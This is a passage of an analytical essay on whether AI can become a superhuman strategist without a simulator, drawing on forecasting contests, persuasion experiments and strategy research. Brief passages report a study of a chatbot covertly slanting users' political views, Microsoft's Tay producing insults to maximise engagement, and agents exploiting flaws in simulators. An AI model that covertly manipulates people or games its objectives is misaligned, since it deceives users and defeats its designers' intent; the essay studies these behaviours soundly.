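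Luck can also produce an impressive record if enough people have a chance at one. During the American project to build an atomic bomb, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked General Leslie Groves what made a general great. Groves said it was winning five battles in a row, and he thought about three generals in every hundred had done it. According to Simkin and Roychowdhury's *Theory of aces: high score by skill or luck?*, Fermi answered that if the two sides in a battle are usually about equal, the chance of winning five in a row is 1 in 32, or about three in every hundred.

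The match shows how little we can learn from five straight victories, though it doesn't prove that generalship is all luck, because Groves was only guessing. Suppose one general in ten wins 60% of evenly matched battles and the rest win 50%. The better generals have a 7.8% chance of winning five in a row, and the others have a 3.1% chance. A general who does it has a 22% chance of being one of the better ones, up from 10%, so we would be wrong nearly four times out of five if we called such generals gifted.

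Simkin and Roychowdhury tested this idea on the German fighter pilots of the First World War, whose victories and casualties are well recorded. They estimated that the pilots differed fairly little in skill and that the top pilots owed their scores mostly to luck. Manfred von Richthofen, the "Red Baron", was credited with more victories than anyone else, but was probably only in the top quarter of active German fighter pilots for skill. In a companion paper, *Theory of Aces: Fame by chance or merit?*, they measured the fame of 392 German aces by the number of web pages that mentioned them, and found that it grew exponentially with victories. If ten more victories doubled a pilot's fame, for example, a pilot with 80 would be 16 times as famous as one with 40. A lucky streak could therefore make a pilot far more famous than others who were just as skilled.

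Being in the top quarter is still a sign of skill, and the British naval records also suggest that some captains were more skilled than others. But luck also contributes to success, so picking out the most successful people in history and looking at their results is a poor way to measure what human minds can do. Kahneman and Klein make a similar point about business books that celebrate leaders for trusting their instincts.

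### Is human strategic competence poor?

In the parts of strategy that researchers have measured, people fall well short of the best use of the information they have. We know this because simple methods have done better. Students who acted out conflicts predicted them about twice as accurately as experts did, and a two-minute warning about overconfidence improved officials' scores. Nobody knows how far whole strategies fall short of the best possible ones. If Betts is right that even a sensible strategy will probably fail, a perfect strategist would often fail too, and better judgement might improve results only modestly.

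Experienced people do better than novices and simple rules at some tasks but not at others. Experience probably helps a great deal in tactics, where officers get practice and fairly clear feedback. Political experts easily outpredicted undergraduates, and tournament forecasters learned to do even better. But campaign professionals were no better than the public at picking persuasive messages, and specialists in conflict were hardly better than students at predicting decisions. Nobody has made a fair comparison for grand strategy, because no country lets novices run its foreign policy as an experiment. The reply that humans learned strategy from life is therefore plausible for battles and short-term political forecasts, but unproven for grand strategy such as Bismarck's.

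People can't all be poor strategists compared with their opponents, because one side's defeat is usually the other's victory. Some are better than others, but we can't tell from contests between humans how they would do against a much stronger player. That player might outclass human generals as thoroughly as a 2800-rated chess player outclasses an 1800-rated one. If so, with equal armies, it would win almost every battle if skill decided them all, but about 60% if luck decided four in five.

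## Have machines out-predicted or out-persuaded people without a simulator?

A machine could do much better than people at war and politics if people do badly because they get little feedback and are inconsistent, but only a little better if the cause is that events are unpredictable. AI systems have now competed with skilled people at forecasting and persuasion, two political tasks that have no simulator, and the results can help show which explanation is right.

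The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly humans working in teams with simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They argue that machines can far outperform people in only a few real-world tasks. In many others, they think most of the remaining error is irreducible and people are already near the limit.

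### Keeping the answers secret

The forecasting systems use large language models, programs such as ChatGPT and Claude that have learned from enormous amounts of text. Testing them on past events can be misleading because that text may contain the answers. Even a model trained before an event may find the result online, for instance in an article with the wrong date. Several early claims that AI had matched superforecasters relied on such tests and may have had this problem.

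The Forecasting Research Institute runs an ongoing test, ForecastBench, that avoids leaks by asking only about events that haven't happened yet. According to Epoch AI, the test's "market" questions come from sites where people bet on or forecast events, and a program generates its "dataset" questions from databases on subjects such as armed conflict, the economy and share prices. Forecasters don't all answer the same questions, so the institute adjusts their Brier scores for question difficulty.

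In 2024, superforecasters came first on ForecastBench, and the median forecast of ordinary members of the public came second, ahead of every AI. By October 2025, the public had dropped to 22nd. Superforecasters still led with a score of 0.081, compared with 0.101 for the best AI, GPT-4.5 (lower is better), according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025). The institute's later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the gap at 0.017, or about a year of AI progress, so the institute expected AI to catch up with superforecasters in November 2026.

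AI systems matched superforecasters a few months earlier than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which often require judgement about one-off events.

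Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and haven't competed since. The comparison therefore relies on the adjustment for difficulty, which the institute agrees becomes less reliable over time. The human score on market questions is also based on only 57 resolved questions. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the objection is sound.

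The forecasting website Metaculus runs a more direct contest between a team of ten professional forecasters, or Pros, and a team of the ten best AI bots. Both teams answer the same questions at about the same time. In the spring 2026 season, the Pros had three days for each question and the bots had an hour and a half. The bots couldn't see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus chose the bots by their results on other questions, so that luck on the shared ones couldn't help a bot qualify.

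When an event happens, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probability to the Pros'. For example, if the bots said 50% and the Pros said 60%, the bots score −18. Zero means the teams did equally well. The table gives the average scores from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The last column shows the probability that would give the bots each average score on an event that happened and that the Pros had called 60% likely.

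| Season | Bots' average score against the Pros | Bots' equivalent of the Pros' 60% |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 54% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 55% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 50% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 49% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 60% |

Each season had new questions and wide margins of error, so the dip in early 2025 doesn't mean that AI got worse. The summer 2026 result has a margin of about six points either way, so either team could be somewhat better. Individual Pros still took the top four places, but the best bot finished ahead of the other six Pros.

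In late 2026, the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best people. But in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) points out that top forecasters already use AI for research, so it may account for part of their score. He is a forecaster who now works with an AI forecasting company, and a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best humans.

### Learning from questions that have been answered

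Developers can train a model to forecast using questions that have already resolved. They choose questions whose answers became known after the model's original training ended, and give the model only news from before the event. The model reasons about each question and states a probability, which a formula scores against the real outcome. Training then makes the kinds of reasoning that scored well more likely. Foresight-32B, a model trained this way, had a Brier score of 0.179 (lower is better) on Metaculus questions it had not trained on. A general model about seven times its size, without this training, scored 0.211.

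Past results can also correct a system's confidence after it has made its forecasts. A common method, Platt scaling, converts each probability *p* into a new one, *q*, using

$$\frac{q}{1-q}=k\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^a$$

*k* and *a* are set to the values that would have scored best on past questions. If *k* is 1 and *a* is 0.5, a forecast of 90% (odds of nine to one) becomes 75% (three to one). Metaculus found that this kind of correction would have improved its bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions.

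This practice doesn't need a simulator because a forecast rarely affects the event. Thousands of models can practise on the same election without changing its result. In Kahneman and Klein's terms, a model gets clear feedback without waiting for it. It can also work through thousands of questions in days, far more than any person could.

But special training on resolved questions doesn't explain most of the progress. Hobbyists built seven of the top ten bots in the spring 2026 contest, and the leading bots mostly relied on general-purpose commercial models. The builders added software that searches the news, makes several forecasts and combines them. Cassi's system, for example, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information on each, and has one language model review forecasts from several others. General improvements in AI seem to have carried over to forecasting,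 although nobody designed the models mainly for that.

The machines' main advantage may be that they can research a question more thoroughly. De Neufville used to think forecasting required a feel for how things tend to go, which people get from experience. He now thinks people often use judgement because the full analysis would take too long. An AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week, and can base nearly every part of a forecast on how often similar things have happened. For one question, his company's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic from the election board's files.

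If he is right, ordinary forecasters do badly largely because they do too little work or do it inconsistently. The superforecasters had already shown that ordinary forecasters were far from the limit of what anyone could predict. We can learn little from the machines' catching up about whether the superforecasters are near that limit. To find out, we need to see whether AI stops improving at about their level.

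### How much better could a forecaster be?

In 2026, two writers disagreed about how much better than people AI will become at forecasting. The blogger Scott Alexander, who started the argument with *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, thinks there is a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters. Daniel Reeves, in *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, expects it to become only slightly superhuman.

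Reeves relies on a study he worked on years earlier. Goel, Reeves and colleagues (2010), in *Prediction Without Markets*, compared betting markets with simple formulas for predicting American football. One formula used only the home team's usual 58% chance of winning and each team's record over its last 16 games:

$$P(\text{home team wins})=0.58+\frac{R_{home}-R_{away}}{2}$$

Here each *R* is the share of those 16 games that the team won. If the home team won 75% of its games and the visitors 25%, the formula gives the home team an 83% chance. When the researchers used it to predict the difference between the two teams' scores, its typical error was only 3% larger than the Las Vegas betting market's. Gamblers bet more than $1.1 billion on football in Nevada in 2008, so they had a strong incentive to look for better cues. Since the market was only slightly more accurate than a formula with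 three numbers, perhaps there was little more useful information to find.

In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander replies that sports leagues deliberately make their games hard to predict. They limit what teams can spend on players and let weak teams choose new players first, because nobody would watch if the same team always won. Politics has no such rules. On the football games, the markets' Brier score was about 0.04 better than the score from always saying 50%. On Metaculus, where most questions are about geopolitics, the Pros' score was 0.13 better than the score from always saying 50%.

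He also questions whether 3% is small. A formula based only on which team was at home had a typical error of 14.5 points. Adding the teams' records reduced this by 0.8, and using the market reduced it by another 0.4. The market's additional information therefore reduced the error half as much as the teams' records did.

Another problem with Reeves's evidence is that gamblers, like the baseball scouts, may have overlooked useful cues. But a large market in which anyone can profit from a better method is much harder to beat than a group of scouts.

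Alexander then estimates how good the best possible AI might be by assuming it will improve on the best people by as much as some earlier advance improved on what came before. The middle column below shows the probability he thinks the AI would have given, on average, to an event that a market gave a 50% chance and that later happened.

| Assumed improvement over the best people | Average probability for an event that happens | How often the AI would be on the right side of 50% |
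|---|---|---|
| As large as that of betting markets over simple formulas | 54% | 64% |
| As large as that of Samotsvety, a team of star forecasters, over ordinary professionals | 56% | 67% |
| As large as that of chess programs over the best human players | 62% | 74% |

The last column, which is not Alexander's, shows that these gains are larger than they look. Suppose the AI says 64% on half of the questions and 36% on the other half, and is well calibrated. Then 64% of the events that happen are ones it rated 64% likely, and the rest are ones it rated 36% likely. The average probability it gave to the events that happened is 0.64 × 64% + 0.36 × 36%, or about 54%. An average gain of four points can therefore mean that the AI picks the right side 64% of the time when the market does no better than chance. A government that often has to choose between two options would find that very valuable.

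These estimates are fragile, however. Each assumes that AI will bring an improvement as large as some past one, but the dispute is over whether that much improvement is possible. Alexander takes Samotsvety's advantage from the team's own track record, which he describes as "something of an advertisement". For chess, he measures a program's superiority by how many pawns it can give away and still win, but a pawn doesn't correspond to any particular amount of foresight. He did many of the conversions roughly and with help from AI, and presents the results as a starting point.

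AI forecasters have also inherited people's habit of underestimating progress in AI. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics during 2026. AI solved one in November.

### Persuasion

Political professionals are hardly better than the public at picking persuasive messages, so outperforming them would not necessarily make an AI impressive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, set a harder test by comparing AI with people who persuade others directly. The AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

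Canvassers talk to many people and find out immediately whether each one donates, so they have good conditions for learning. If they had been near the limit of what persuasion can achieve, no machine could have been nearly three times as effective. The result therefore counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people are close to that limit.

The newer experiment doesn't settle their prediction, which was about persuading people to act against their own interests. They had already discussed an earlier test in which an AI tried to get people to give a £20 bonus to charity, and they considered it weak evidence because people often donate willingly. The same objection applies to the newer experiment, since it is easier to get people to support a good cause than to hand over their savings or betray their country.

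Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested covert persuasion, a more worrying method, in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. In an experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot secretly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people.

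Someone who controlled a popular chatbot would therefore have gained little from quietly slanting its answers on this policy. The covert chatbot could argue only when the subject arose, while the open one could present its whole case at once and answer each objection. But both figures are for AI, and neither measures how well a human persuader would have done. A 21-point change on an economic policy may also be much easier to produce than a change in which party someone votes for.

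### Was the prediction wrong?

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that events are already falsifying both halves of their prediction. It points out that AI had overtaken the median member of the public at forecasting. But the prediction was about trained people, especially in teams, and such a team finished level with the bots in the summer Metaculus contest. This half of the prediction still held in December 2026, but only barely, whereas a year and a half earlier the same kind of team had won easily.

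On persuasion, the reply cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than people in most one-to-one debates when it could tailor its arguments to the listener. The results of Hackenburg and colleagues are stronger, because their AI faced experts. The reply also mentions suicides that people have linked to chatbots. These cases involve terrible harm, but they can't show that a machine was more persuasive than a human would have been.

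Reeves thinks forecasting is a poor test of the essay's wider argument. Narayanan and Kapoor think people already perform close to the best possible level at most things, with chess as an exception. Reeves thinks most things leave people a lot of room for improvement and that forecasting is the exception. If he is right, an AI strategist might be barely better than a good human team at forecasting events but much better at persuading allies or working out a plan.

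### What a strategist needs besides these skills

Forecasting and persuasion are both part of strategy, but contestants in the forecasting contests mostly predict what will happen, not what would happen after each possible choice. AI seems weaker at such conditional forecasts. Alexander reports that it did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to thought AI still lagged behind top superforecasters.

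Even an accurate conditional forecast can lead to a bad decision. Suppose an ultimatum lowers the chance of war from 50% to 40% in severe crises and from 10% to 5% in mild ones. Suppose also that 80% of crises with an ultimatum are severe, but only 20% of crises without one are. War will then follow 33% of the crises with an ultimatum and 18% of those without. A forecaster would be right to expect war more often after an ultimatum, but a leader could wrongly conclude from this forecast that ultimatums cause war.

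The Forecasting Research Institute is trying out *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game, because resolved forecasting questions can't show what another choice would have led to. In the game, researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what happens. That would measure whether AI can predict the effects of decisions in a game, but that skill might not carry over to real governments.

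Persuasion experiments come closer to strategy because the AI acts and researchers can measure the effect. Researchers can also repeat the test with thousands of people, which no government can do with a war. But the listener isn't a rival with their own plan. An opposing party could use an equally persuasive AI on the same voters, and a hostile government might refuse to talk to an AI.

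## Does an AI need a simulator to become a good strategist?

AI systems learned to forecast and persuade without a simulator, but a strategist also has to choose a course of action against an opponent who responds. Those results therefore don't fully answer the bold form of the simulator objection, which rules out a superhuman AI strategist altogether. The argument runs as follows:

1. Programs became superhuman at games by practising millions of times in an exact copy of the game, with fixed rules and a clear result.
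2. War and politics have no such copy, and nobody can build one.
3. Without such a copy, a machine cannot become a superhuman strategist.
4. Therefore, AI will not become a superhuman strategist.

The statements about games and war are close to the truth, but alone they show only that winning at games is weak evidence about strategy. The conclusion also depends on the claim that a machine has no other way to learn. People who doubt that AI will master strategy have defended versions of that claim for quite different reasons.

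### Perfect copies and clear goals

Several AI researchers had already made this objection in 2018, in Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World*. Chelsea Finn, who was using AI to control robot arms, said all the famous results came from "settings where you can perfectly simulate the world". Her arms could learn basic physics in simulation, but simulations left out the details of touching a surface, so an arm needed real practice to screw on a bottle cap. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, added that a true model of an environment is very different from one a machine has estimated, especially when reality is complex.

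War and politics are hard to simulate mainly because nobody can list everything an enemy government might do, not because information is hidden. In 2017, a program called Libratus, which had learned poker by playing against itself, beat four professional players over 20 days without seeing their cards. Its designers could deal it as many practice hands as they liked because they knew every card in the deck and every legal bet.

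The computer scientist Pedro Domingos stressed another difference, that games come with a goal a program can measure. Microsoft built its chatbot Tay to engage people on Twitter, and racist insults turned out to do this best. The company withdrew Tay in less than a day. A similar mistake would be easy to make with war. The usual databases of wars record Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait as a victory, so an AI trained on them would treat the invasion as a success to imitate.

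### Why long plans are hard to learn

Barak and Edelman add a mathematical reason for doubt. Many programs learn by trying actions and getting a reward at the end. If any step can lead to a dead end, the chance of learning something useful shrinks exponentially as the plan gets longer. If each step has a 95% chance of avoiding a dead end, a plan with ten steps succeeds 60% of the time, but a plan with 100 steps succeeds only 0.6% of the time. An agent would need about 170 attempts, on average, to complete the longer plan once. AlphaZero could play that many games in a fraction of a second, while a country that fought one war every ten years would need 1,700 years to make as many attempts.

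A game-playing program can also return to an earlier position and try a different move, which no government can do. Barak and Edelman therefore expect AI to be most useful for work that somebody can grade quickly, such as writing software or designing a bridge. They think an AI engineer could easily outdo an unaided human engineer, but an AI chief executive would have little or no advantage over a human one.

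The calculation assumes that the agent learns nothing until the end, which is rarely true. A general finds out within days whether the troops captured a bridge, and can learn from that. But such early signals can mislead. Luttwak argued that a victory can alarm neutral states and bring the enemy new allies. An AI that learned only to win battles might therefore lose wars as a result.

Barak and Edelman's other argument would apply even to an AI with excellent training. They compare long-range strategy to weather forecasting, where complicated models do much better than simple ones a few days ahead but lose their advantage after that. In their replies to readers, they added that the simpler part of any rule accounts for most of its accuracy in the long run.

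This does imply diminishing returns to intelligence, but the remaining advantage could still be large. If small errors about the present doubled in size every month during a conflict, an AI that knew the present 1,000 times more accurately than its enemy could see about ten months further ahead, because ten doublings multiply an error by about 1,000. Another thousandfold improvement would add only ten more months. But a government that could see ten months further than its enemy would have a large advantage, even if neither could see ten years ahead. Nobody knows how fast errors grow in politics, and Barak and Edelman don't claim that politics is chaotic in the strict mathematical sense.

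Barak and Edelman also ask who would follow a machine's long-range plan. In their thought experiment, a company with an AI chief executive competes with one that has a human chief executive and AI advisers. An adviser can explain its suggestions, for example by saying that selling a product at a loss will increase market share. The AI chief executive's plan may be more like a queen sacrifice in chess, which makes sense only to someone who has worked through a huge number of possible replies. They doubt that a sensible board would trust such a plan blindly.

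Military writers disagree about this too. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence, argues that advanced AI should shape American command decisions even at the strategic level, although its most decisive recommendations will often be hard for people to understand. The publisher's foreword to Pfaff's *Fighting with Data* (2026), a US Army War College monograph, is closer to Barak and Edelman's view. It says the advantage will come from combining people and machines well, not from replacing military judgement with faster computation. But a plan can be good even if a commander refuses to follow it, so this dispute is more about how much influence an AI strategist would have than about whether one could exist.

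### What Swedish army tests show about leaders

Barak and Edelman support their view with data on Swedish leaders. They argue that if processing information quickly and accurately were the key to running a company or a country, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of the population on tests of that ability, but Swedish leaders do not.

*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) linked the army test results of Swedish men born between 1951 and 1980 to their later occupations. Nearly all the men took a written reasoning test at 18 or 19. A psychologist also interviewed those who scored average or better and rated their potential as military leaders. Both scores run from 1 to 9.

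| Occupation | Reasoning score | Standard deviations above the mean (approximate) | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 6.4 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 6.1 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 6.4 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 6.8 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 | 5.8 |
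| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 6.5 |

These figures do refute the idea that nearly all leaders are geniuses. The test gives its top mark, 9, to everyone in the highest 4%, so it can't distinguish the clever from the exceptional. But if nearly all heads of large firms were in the top 0.1%, their average would be close to 9, and it is only 6.7.

However, the table only shows who gets each job. Doctors may score higher mainly because medical schools choose students by their academic results, while voters don't choose candidates by their grades. To find out whether intelligence brings diminishing returns in leadership, researchers would have to compare the decisions of mayors with high and low scores.

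People with more responsibility also scored higher on the reasoning test. Heads of large firms did better than heads of small ones, and members of parliament did better than local councillors, who averaged 5.9. If intelligence mattered less as decisions became larger and more distant, we might expect the opposite. But top jobs may simply attract more clever applicants because they bring more money and prestige.

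Even if boards always chose the best person for the job, most chief executives would not be exceptionally clever, because the job requires other qualities too. Suppose boards pick the top one in every 1,000 people on some mixture of intelligence, energy, charm and other traits. If that mixture follows a normal distribution, the people chosen will average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean on it. If intelligence has a correlation of 0.25 with the mixture, their average intelligence will be only about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, which is the Swedish figure for the heads of large firms. Every extra point of intelligence helps equally in this example, so the Swedish figure can arise without diminishing returns to intelligence.

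Boards may also fail to recognise good strategists. Barak and Edelman think companies would hire cleverer chief executives if that made the companies better off, since they already pay their current ones so much. But high pay shows only that a board wants the best candidate. If a chief executive makes a few major decisions whose results take years to appear, the board may have no reliable way to tell who the best candidate is.

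The Swedish data are therefore weak evidence about AI. They suggest that leadership depends on much more than reasoning ability, which Barak and Edelman's critics could accept. They can't show how a strategist far outside the human range would perform.

### Explaining a single case

Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (Journal of Strategic Studies), object to AI commanders on logical grounds. They argue that war demands abduction, which means finding the best explanation for the evidence in a particular case, and that machine learning can only do induction, which means generalising from examples. For instance, a commander who finds an enemy camp deserted, with its fires still burning, has to work out whether the enemy has fled or prepared an ambush. Counting earlier deserted camps may not help much. Hunter and Bowen argue that neither more data nor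 more computing power will enable machine learning to do abduction.

If they were right, even a good simulator of war would not be enough, since it can only provide more data. But the contrast between commanders and machines is less sharp than they suggest. The officers Klein studied on Aegis cruisers usually matched the situation to a familiar type, which looks more like induction than abduction. Only occasionally did the officers build a story to explain the evidence. Grand strategy may need such stories more often, because fewer of its problems are familiar.

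How a system learns also doesn't determine what kinds of reasoning it can do. Language models learn from examples, but the AI forecasters that matched professional teams had to weigh competing explanations of one-time events. Hunter and Bowen were writing about "narrow" AI, systems built for one kind of task, and they regarded general AI as science fiction. But the AI forecasters mostly ran on general-purpose models.

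Their point about unfamiliar situations is stronger. One case they cite is a 2023 match in which a human beat a strong Go program, years after programs had become superhuman at the game. So even a program that could practise in a perfect simulator had weaknesses an opponent could find, and a real enemy would look hard for them.

NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* describes a similar worry. A skilled person can learn a new video game in perhaps tens of hours, while game-playing programs need far more practice, and a machine that can't cope with an unfamiliar game is unlikely to cope with the real world. AI has since improved a great deal at a simpler version of this task. The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 test puts players in small, unfamiliar environments and leaves them to work out the rules. When the foundation launched it in March 2026, leading models scored under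 1%. By November, Zvi Mowshowitz reported, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70% on the standard version and 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. These puzzles are much easier to understand than a war, but the scores show that an AI can quickly learn a task it has never practised.

### What human success can prove

The simulator objection is about superhuman strategy, so the usual reply, that people such as Bismarck learned strategy without a simulator, doesn't fully answer it. No human example can show that a superhuman level is possible. Defenders of the reply also need to argue that a machine could learn more than people do from the same kind of experience, perhaps because it could remember every case and apply its lessons consistently.

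People also had some practice. The Prussian army that fought Bismarck's wars had trained its officers with wargames for decades. Those games were far from exact copies of war, so the Prussian example counts against the claim that strategists can learn only from an exact copy. But it doesn't show that they can learn without practice.

How much is left of the reply depends on how good people really are.

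**People may be poor strategists by every standard.** If so, experienced strategists would do no better than novices or simple rules, and Bismarck may have been the luckiest of many ambitious ministers. The reply would then have no example to support it. But this wouldn't prove that machines need a simulator, because people might have failed through faults that a machine doesn't share. We can't rule out this possibility for grand strategy, because nobody has fairly compared experienced leaders with novices.

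**Human strategists may be poor only compared with ideal play.** A chess player at a local club would lose every game to Stockfish, but has clearly learned to play chess. If human strategists are like this, they show that a mind can learn useful strategy without a simulator, and their mistakes leave room for a machine to do better. The evidence fits this case fairly well for battlefield tactics and political forecasts a few months ahead.

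**People may owe their success to technology and shared knowledge.** Barak and Edelman point out that humanity achieved the scientific revolution with much the same brains as its hunter-gatherer ancestors. Newton didn't need to be cleverer than Archimedes, because he could build on many more discoveries. Similarly, an army with railways and modern rifles may defeat one without them even if its general is mediocre. Its victory is then weak evidence about its strategy, because a brilliant general and a poor one might both have won.

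The last case is also awkward for Barak and Edelman. If shared knowledge matters more than individual intelligence, AI has a large advantage, because it can absorb so much of what people have written. They estimate that an average worker reads or hears about ten pages a day, or roughly 2 million tokens (words or parts of words) a year. At that rate, a worker would need about 500,000 years to get through the trillion tokens they expected future AI systems to train on. They wrote 5 million years, apparently because of an arithmetic error. They argue from this comparison that an AI will learn most of its skills in training and relatively little on the job. But a strategist that starts with so much recorded history may not need to learn as much on the job as a person does. Its opponents, however, would have access to the same histories and to AI advisers that had read them.

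Weak human play would also lower the standard that an AI has to reach to count as superhuman.

### What a simulator would add

We can test the claim that AI needs a simulator by asking what a simulator provides and whether anything else could provide it. This test doesn't depend on the human example.

A simulator can't create patterns that the real world lacks. A machine could practise forever on a perfect simulator of a fair lottery and never learn to pick the winning numbers. If grand strategy is like that, AI will do badly at it with or without a simulator. The objection therefore holds only if war and politics contain lessons worth learning and real experience is too scarce to teach them.

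Kahneman and Klein's five conditions for building a useful formula help to show what is missing. A chess simulator meets them all.

| Condition | Chess in a simulator | Battlefield tactics | Grand strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adequate list of variables | The rules supply it | Mostly known, such as terrain and weapons | Nobody has one |
| A measurable outcome | Win, draw or loss | Usually clear in an exercise | Often in dispute for decades |
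| Many similar cases | As many as needed | Thousands of exercises, if armies record them | A few dozen wars, most of them very different |
| A benefit that justifies the cost | Practice is cheap | Probably | Yes, because mistakes are so costly |
| Stable conditions | The rules never change | Weapons and methods change over years | Each war can change the next one |

An army could supply much of what an AI needs to learn tactics by keeping good records of its exercises. The AI could learn from every battalion's exercises, while an officer learns mainly from their own. It could also apply weak cues as consistently as a formula. An AI running election campaigns could learn from the tests of advertisements that campaigns already run. Neither AI would need a simulator of a whole war or election.

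Pooling records helps much less with grand strategy. Lindley and Schildkraut found only 79 sizeable wars between states from 1815 to 1991. Older wars could be added, but the lessons of a war fought with muskets may not apply to one fought with missiles. Histories also can't show what would have happened if a government had chosen differently.

Partial simulations could fill some of this gap. Students who acted out a conflict predicted its outcome much better than experts who only thought about it, and language models could act out the same conflict thousands of times. Barak and Edelman themselves think that such models could realistically simulate how a decision might turn out. An AI might then learn the basics in simulation and the rest from a smaller amount of real experience, as Finn's robot arm did.

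A machine that practices in a flawed simulator can learn to exploit the flaws. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* retells an old and probably invented story about the Vietnam War, in which officials fed their data into a computer on a Friday and asked when they would win. On Monday they found a card that read, "You won in 1965." Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025), in *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*, have a similar worry about current warfare, which they think is increasingly fought against a one-dimensional digital picture of the enemy.

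More computing power can make this problem worse. Suppose an AI uses a simulator to compare 100 plans that each have a 50% chance of success, and the simulator's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. On average, the best-looking plan will seem to have about a 75% chance of success, although it is no better than the others. If the AI compares a million plans, the best-looking one will seem almost certain to succeed. Chess programs don't have this problem when they look ahead, because their simulator always gives the correct position after each move.

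But a flawed simulator can still be useful if its errors are not much larger than the real differences between plans. If the true chances of success also have a standard deviation of ten points, the best-looking of the 100 plans will seem to have about an 85% chance but will really have about 68%. The AI would be overconfident, but it would still have found a much better plan than one picked at random.

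Nobody knows how large those errors would be for grand strategy, which is the best remaining argument for the objection. Engineers can check a simulated robot arm against a real one within minutes. Hunter and Bowen cite a computer reconstruction of 73 Easting, a tank battle in the 1991 Gulf War. Researchers can check such a reconstruction against what happened, but they can't check what it shows would have happened under different orders. A simulated crisis between nuclear powers would be even harder to check, and an enemy who knew about the simulator could deliberately act in ways it didn't predict.

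The best answer to the objection is that AI has already matched or passed skilled people at forecasting and at some kinds of persuasion without an exact simulation of either, so it is hard to defend a general rule that machines need one to master a task. An AI might learn negotiation from thousands of real business deals, tactics from recorded exercises, and campaigning from tests on voters. Whether these skills would make it good at grand strategy is uncertain, because human skill at one level of war often fails to carry over to the next. An AI could end up with the fractionated expertise that Kahneman and Klein describe in people, who are skilled at some tasks in their field but not others. Leaders who had seen it succeed at smaller tasks might then trust it too much when deciding whether to go to war.
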